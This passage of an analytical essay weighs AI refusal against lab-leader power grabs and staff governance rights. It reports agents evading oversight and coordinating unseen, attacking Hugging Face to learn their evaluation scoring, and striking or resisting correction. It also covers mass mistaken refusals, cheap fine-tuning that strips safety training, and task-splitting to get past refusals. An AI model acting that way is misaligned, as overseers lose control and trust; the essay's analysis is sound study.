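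Finally, a coup would require the group to have much better AI than those who might stop it. This premise is the least certain because several companies have models of similar strength. But a lab could pull ahead if its agents sped up its own research, and outsiders might not know how capable its unreleased models were. A chief executive who only wanted to deceive the board would not need a lead over rival labs.

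Davidson and colleagues propose refusal by AI models as one of several safeguards against coups. They recommend that developers adopt rules against helping with coups and train their models to follow them. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties and access to the most powerful systems for several independent groups.

### What three companies ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help with such seizures even if the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, notes that Anthropic both permits and encourages such refusals.

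Claude is supposed to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether people are gaining it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. It must never help with the most extreme attempts to take control of a society, and must use its own judgement in lesser cases.

Anthropic gives even higher priority to human oversight of AI. Claude may act as a "conscientious objector", but it should not lie, sabotage work, escape, or resist being retrained or shut down. If Anthropic's official processes engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but still accept retraining. Claude's constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it.

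In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argues that it would otherwise be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. The October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the model within them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

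Those boundaries rule out some abuses. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised that its models would not be used for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these red lines unchanged in the October version. He also welcomed a new section telling models to support correction and shutdown and to flag any disagreement with decisions. An OpenAI model can therefore object, but only OpenAI can write the highest-level rules, so a leader who controlled that process could remove the inconvenient ones.

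On 14 September, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

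Putting human control first protects people from a model that acts on its own, but the many-hands argument is about the danger that the person in control gives a terrible order and the model carries it out. Of the three companies, Anthropic addresses that danger most directly.

### Whether the refusals would hold

The people who train a model can change what it refuses. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) used a service that lets customers adapt a model to remove much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20. Developers can add safeguards to such services, but a lab's leader controls both the model and the safeguards.

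Few outside rules would stop a leader from ordering the change. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as an alignment tool that creates no legal liability. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of amending it, though he thinks it is far too early to make amendments difficult. Anthropic will need to correct mistakes in the document, and a procedure that makes corrections easy also makes it easy to remove a refusal.

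If a lab's agents refused an order, its leader might still need a few specialists to retrain them, and those specialists could decline. They would lose this veto once agents could retrain models unaided. Anthropic asks Claude not to protect its own traits when it helps to train other models. Claude is also supposed to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, but it would have to recognise that the retraining was part of one. That could be difficult, because the order might be to reduce unnecessary refusals, which is nearly always routine product work.

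Copies of a model also share dispositions. Suppose a leader needs 20 people for an illegal scheme, and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 1 in 1,250. If 20 copies of one model do the work instead, and there is a 30% chance that its training has made it refuse such orders, the chance that they all cooperate is 70%. If the copies did refuse, the leader could not look for a more willing one among them, as he could among human staff. But he could privately try hundreds of wordings until one worked, or divide the scheme into tasks that each look harmless. Repeated attempts would be riskier with an employee, who would remember having refused and might warn colleagues.

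Anthropic says Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices" because many people send it similar requests. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message before deciding how to respond, which may also help when someone splits up a harmful task. It also warns against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

If a lab's AI agents share a mistaken refusal policy, they will all make the same mistake. An employee who wrongly refuses usually holds up one project, but if the agents all mistook a lawful reorganisation for a seizure of power, they could stop most of the lab's work at once. Even a model that rarely errs could make far more mistaken refusals than correct ones. If one order in a million is a real abuse of power, a model that refuses 90% of abusive orders and one in every 1,000 legitimate ones will make roughly 1,000 mistaken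 refusals for every correct one. Managers who see so many false alarms will probably want a way to override them, which a dishonest manager could also use.

### Declining a task and obstructing people

Suppose a chief executive orders an agent to delete the results of a failed safety test. If the agent refuses, it leaves the files alone and says that it will not delete them. The chief executive can still delete them by hand or ask someone else. The agent takes those choices away if it obstructs the order by pretending to have deleted the files, hiding a copy or locking the chief executive out of the system.

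People sometimes admire employees who obstruct their employers, and someone who copied a lab's files and gave them to a regulator might be a hero. But developers have good reasons to hold AI agents to a stricter standard for now. A forged document could persuade an agent that its owners were criminals, and thousands of copies might act on it at once. Nobody can yet reliably check what a model is trying to achieve. An agent that has learned to evade its owners for a good cause could also use those skills to stop them from correcting a fault in its values.

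Anthropic accepts the drawbacks of this caution. It asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now and not to secretly hold back effort. An agent that followed these rules could refuse to join a cover-up, but it could not leak the evidence or hold a hidden research strike like the one DeepMind's London organisers proposed. If a lab replaced its safety testers with such agents, it might still face some refusals, but the agents would not warn outsiders as human testers could.

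Declining a task also becomes harder to distinguish from obstructing it as staff numbers fall. In a lab with thousands of engineers, a leader can ask one of them to do a task that an AI agent declines. But if every worker is a copy of the same model, the leader has nobody else to ask until someone retrains the model or buys access to another.

### Whether AI agents could strike

In June 2026 Peter McCluskey considered on his blog, Bayesian Investor, whether AI agents could strike, rather than only refuse single orders. He thought that agents would find it harder to gain leverage than people who were equally important to a company, because the company could restore an earlier copy of an agent from a backup. The strikers would need to persuade each restored copy to join them or depend on help from people.

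The bargaining argument about the leader's fallback supports this. The leader may find it hard to replace the knowledge of a striking researcher, but can replace a striking AI agent with a backup that has nearly everything the agent had except its reasons for striking. A backup would be less useful if the model's training made it reliably refuse the order, since the restored copy would refuse too.

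McCluskey also doubted that agents could organise, since they have little ability to keep their goals over time and few ways to reach other copies of themselves. He thought appealing to the public was more practical. An AI system might persuade a few well-known bloggers that someone at the company had lied to it, and ask readers to boycott the company until it disciplined that person. He was unsure whether this would be good, because it might restrain a reckless chief executive, but an AI system could also use it to resist improvements to its goals. After one such campaign, companies would probably train later models to be more subservient.

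He then had to correct himself. Many of OpenAI's agents had been communicating for a month when he wrote the post, and no human had noticed. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, put the number at about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seemed, to learn how their evaluation was scored. Agents can evidently coordinate on a large scale, but these were not checking a leader's power or protesting about anything.

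In an experiment published early in 2026, AI agents used language much closer to that of a labour dispute. Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, tested whether working conditions change the political attitudes that AI agents express. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to Fortune's *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork*. They told each agent that it belonged to a four-person team and had to summarise a technical document by strict rules.

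The researchers varied four conditions, which Gizmodo's *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose* describes:

- The workload was either light or a grind of repeated forced revisions.
- Messages from the manager were either warm or curt.
- Rewards were equal, included a bonus for performance or at random, or went only to the human workers.
- Some agents faced a threat of replacement if they failed, and others did not.

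Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents given grinding work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system they worked in. Only Claude also moved towards supporting redistribution and labour unions. Tone and pay made little difference. The agents then wrote tweets and opinion pieces, and "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that most distinguished the writing of agents given grinding work from that of agents given light work.

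This is weak evidence that the agents wanted anything. Language models learn from human writing, including complaints about bad jobs, and Hall suspects that the grind leads them to adopt the persona of someone in an unpleasant workplace. Asking for an opinion piece makes political language more likely, and the word most distinctive of one condition can still be rare. The work did not alter the models' weights, and the findings cover what the agents wrote, not whether they stopped working. Unequal pay hardly affected the agents, which would be odd if they had been pursuing their own interests. The researchers say they are not claiming that the agents are conscious.

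The notes the agents left are more relevant to whether AI refusal could be a dependable check. When the agents were asked to write instructions for future agents doing the same job, they almost always discussed their working conditions. Such notes could carry an attitude from one session to the next, which McCluskey had thought agents could hardly do. Agents' willingness to follow a lab's order might then depend partly on how many times someone had made earlier agents rewrite a summary.

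## Turning temporary leverage into lasting rights

A lab can retrain an AI agent that refuses an order, so staff who expect agents to take over their work cannot rely on those agents to object in their place. While the lab still needs its staff, they could demand rights that will outlast that need.

A leader's promise is not enough, because the leader can break it once the pressure ends. In 2000, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this problem to explain why European rulers extended the vote in the nineteenth century. Rulers facing unrest could promise to share their wealth, but they could go back on this once the unrest ended. Extending the vote was more believable because it changed who would make later decisions. A chief executive who promises never to release a model over the testers' objections has the same problem, since the testers can punish a broken promise this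 year but may not be able to in three years.

How long a right lasts depends on who can repeal it, who can enforce it and whether it still works after the staff shrinks. Google could drop its weapons pledge by editing a web page, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Even a formal arrangement may not survive a change of leaders. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that governance has to work under "successors who are not as congenial", and cited Ben & Jerry's as a warning. Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission to an independent board, but the two later fought in court over the board's powers.

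A lasting right also costs a lab more than a single concession. Suppose a walkout this year would cost the lab $10 billion, and a staff veto over releases would cost it $2 billion a year. To avoid the walkout, the lab's leader would accept a veto lasting up to five years. If better agents reduced the cost of a walkout to $4 billion next year, the leader would accept only two years. Drawing out the talks therefore helps the leader and hurts the staff.

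### Anthropic's employee shares

Anthropic has given its staff a small formal role in its governance. It listed in November with five classes of shares, which *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares with those of other founder-controlled companies. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the numbers of board seats.

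| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |
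| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Class E shares carry no claim on profits. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the limited matters as "specified protections". A month before the filing, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) relayed a report that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The most important of these matters is probably the trust's power over the board, since Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

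If the founders cannot remove the trust's directors without the employees' support, Class E is a modest check on them, because the staff could vote no. But the staff could not use that vote to stop a release, and even the board's role in releases is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on releases.

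The trust would be of limited help to worried employees. Its trustees, who choose their own successors, can appoint directors who share the staff's concerns, but they have no authority over daily management and cannot hold back a model themselves. Employees also could not defeat the founders by winning over Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, because both hold Class N shares.

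The employees' ordinary Class A shares could matter more if the founders fell out, because when most of the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in proportion to the Class A votes, including those of employees. Staff lose this influence as they sell their shares. The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will not be able to replace the whole board at once.

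Class E has better legal protection than a pledge. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights. Shareholders can also ask a Delaware court to enforce the charter. The founders therefore could not vote on their own to abolish the employees' powers, although a merger can sometimes get around this protection unless the charter rules that out.

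A fall in headcount is harder to guard against. Suppose Class E decides by simple majority and people lose their shares when they leave. The founders make a proposal that 60% of the staff oppose. At a company of 5,300, they would have to dismiss 1,061 opponents to win the vote. At a company of 50, dismissing 11 would be enough, and so would hiring 11 supporters. If AI agents could do the work of those 11, the company would lose very little by dismissing them. A two-thirds requirement would raise the number of dismissals needed at the smaller company to 20.

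Letting people keep their shares after they leave would remove the reason to dismiss them. However, if Anthropic shrank to 50 employees, thousands of former employees would hold nearly all the votes. They would know little about its latest models, and some would work for its competitors. A better rule might count everyone who worked there six months before the founders made their proposal, including anyone dismissed since. But the founders could still reduce the staff to 50 loyal people over several years before making any proposal.

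### Agreements made before automation

Dockworkers on the US West Coast sold their consent to automation while employers still needed it. In 1960 their union, led by Harry Bridges, gave up rules that limited the weight of each load and required more men than some jobs needed. The shipping companies paid $29 million over five and a half years. They also promised that machines would not cost fully registered dockworkers their jobs, guaranteed them minimum weekly pay if machines reduced their work, and gave $7,920 to those who retired at 65 after 25 years' service. Newer and casual workers got no such guarantee.

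Trade grew so much that nobody needed the guaranteed pay, and the two sides dropped it in 1966. Shipping containers then took away much of the work. The dockworkers went on strike for about 130 days in 1971 and 1972 and won a new pay guarantee. The workforce had shrunk, largely through retirement, but the union survived, and in 2023 it negotiated a contract for about 22,000 people.

The union's greatest protection was a hiring system that predated the 1960 deal. Since the 1930s, employers had hired dockworkers through halls where the union chose the dispatchers, and the two sides jointly controlled the register of workers. Unlike a lab's leader, a company could not drop objectors and pick their replacements by itself.

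Lab employees who copied the 1960 bargain might become richer without gaining any control. The dockworkers gave up their say over how employers used machines in return for a share of the savings. Researchers already share in the gains through their equity, and those worried about safety want the kind of say that the dockworkers gave up.

Hollywood's writers won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023, after a strike of 148 days. Under their contract, studios can't treat AI output as a writer's work or make writers use AI, and must tell writers if any material given to them came from AI. Most series must also employ between three and six writers, depending on the number of episodes. In return, the writers went back to work and the studios kept the right to use AI within these limits. The writers did not win a ban on training AI with their scripts.

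The staffing rules apply only if a studio makes a series. In the 2023–24 season, television writing jobs fell by 42%, according to the writers' guild, mainly because studios ordered fewer shows. A lab could similarly keep a promise to have people test every released model while moving its most dangerous work to models it never releases. The writers' contract also expired in May 2026, so the writers had to defend its limits on AI after less than three years, with whatever leverage they had by then.

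Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won stronger limits on automation. In June 2024 their union broke off contract talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process lorries without union labour. A three-day strike in October brought a pay rise of about 62% over six years, and a final agreement followed in January 2025. Employers may not introduce fully automated equipment. The union accepted partly automated cranes and other new technology, but employers must create jobs when they add the cranes. The agreement lasts until September 2030, and there has been little time so far to see whether it protects jobs or sends cargo to other ports.

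The dispute in Mobile shows how such a right is enforced. Somebody on the site noticed the gate, and an organisation with tens of thousands of members was ready to stop work over it. All three groups had a union that could sign a contract, monitor it and replace members who left. Lab staff mostly lack such a body, outside the DeepMind union campaign in London, so an agreement might have nobody to enforce it once its negotiators left.

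### Refusal clauses, board seats and embedded auditors

An individual right to refuse, one of the DeepMind union's demands, could go into each employment contract. The company could not withdraw it from existing staff without their agreement, and an employee dismissed for using it could sue. But it would protect only the person who refused, and an AI agent could still do the task. To affect the decision, staff would also need a rule requiring people to do certain work, like the writers' minimum staffing rule. For example, the lab could promise not to release a model until three safety testers had each approved the results.

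Employee seats on the board would give staff a vote on a wider range of decisions. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, German law gives employee representatives half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees managers. Shareholders usually still prevail because the chair they choose can break a tie. At companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, employees generally get a third of the seats. Most smaller companies need no employee directors, so a lab that shrank to 50 people would lose the right just when automation had made it most useful. A lab could avoid this by writing the seats into its charter without a minimum headcount.

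A 1994 German reform provides some evidence on what employee directors do. It ended the requirement for them at newly founded stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones had to keep them. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded just before and just after the change. Employee directors had little effect on wages, and companies that had them invested more in equipment and buildings. This is evidence against the idea that employee directors would block new technology, and also against the idea that a minority of seats would let staff stop a leader. The directors in the study had a third of the votes and usually wanted the company to grow.

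Outside auditors could act as a check on a lab's leaders however few employees it had. An embedded auditor works inside the lab, reads internal messages, runs tests and questions staff, much as METR did at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as committing the company to embedded evaluators even if its competitors do not follow, though Anthropic wants other steps to slow development to be industry-wide. But a lab that invites an auditor in can also ask it to leave, and can redact its report, as Anthropic did with METR's.

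Nuclear power provides a stronger model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating plant. The plant's owner cannot dismiss them, and the commission can order a reactor to shut down. It also limits how long inspectors stay at one site, because those who work beside a plant's staff for years may start to see problems the way the staff do. Inspectors with the same access at a lab could tell a regulator about a failed safety test within hours. But they could not delay a release by refusing to work, as staff might, so the regulator would need the power to stop it.

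Auditors also need people who will talk to them. If a lab had 50 employees and thousands of agents, its auditors would depend heavily on records the agents produced. One frank engineer might save them weeks of searching. Staff who can still bargain for embedded auditors should therefore also ask for the right to speak to them without a manager's permission, a right that OpenAI's dismissed safety researchers evidently did not have.

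### Whether staff should have this power

Nobody elected the employees of AI labs. Many are rich, they own shares in the companies they would be restraining, and their opinions may differ greatly from the public's. The Pentagon complained that Anthropic's leaders, as suppliers, should not dictate to the armed forces, and the same objection applies equally to the company's engineers. A government that answers to voters has a better claim to decide military policy than either the leaders or the engineers.

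Nobody elected the leaders either. At Anthropic, the founders control the general vote and the trustees choose one another. Weakening the staff would give more power to the founders and trustees, not to the public. A refusal is also more limited than an order. If employees refuse to release a model, a court, legislature or new board can still decide what to do with it. Dangerous knowledge is much harder to take back once a released model has spread it.

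This reply shows that staff may be no worse than their leaders, which is a weak argument for giving them a permanent veto. Delay also does harm if the model would have helped cure a disease or if a less careful competitor takes the lead. Employees could trade their veto for higher pay. OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to remove directors who were trying to hold the chief executive to account. The objection also grows stronger as the staff shrinks, because 50 people chosen by one chief executive are less likely to hold a range of views than 5,300 employees are.

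Giving lab employees a right to delay decisions, but not to make them, would answer much of this. Britain's House of Lords, which is also unelected, can delay most bills for about a year to give the elected chamber time to reconsider, but it cannot block them permanently. Lab employees could similarly be allowed to delay a decision for a few weeks, with an independent body making the final decision.

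OpenAI's nonprofit already has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards, under a 2025 agreement between the company and California's attorney general, according to Stokel-Walker. Staff could ask for a rule that if a fifth of the researchers object to a release, it must wait 30 days while the committee reviews it. They would need to get the rule added to the agreement so that a later chief executive couldn't easily repeal it. The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but many of the nonprofit's other directors also serve on the company's, so the committee might side with management. Even then, the attorney general could ask to see the objections.
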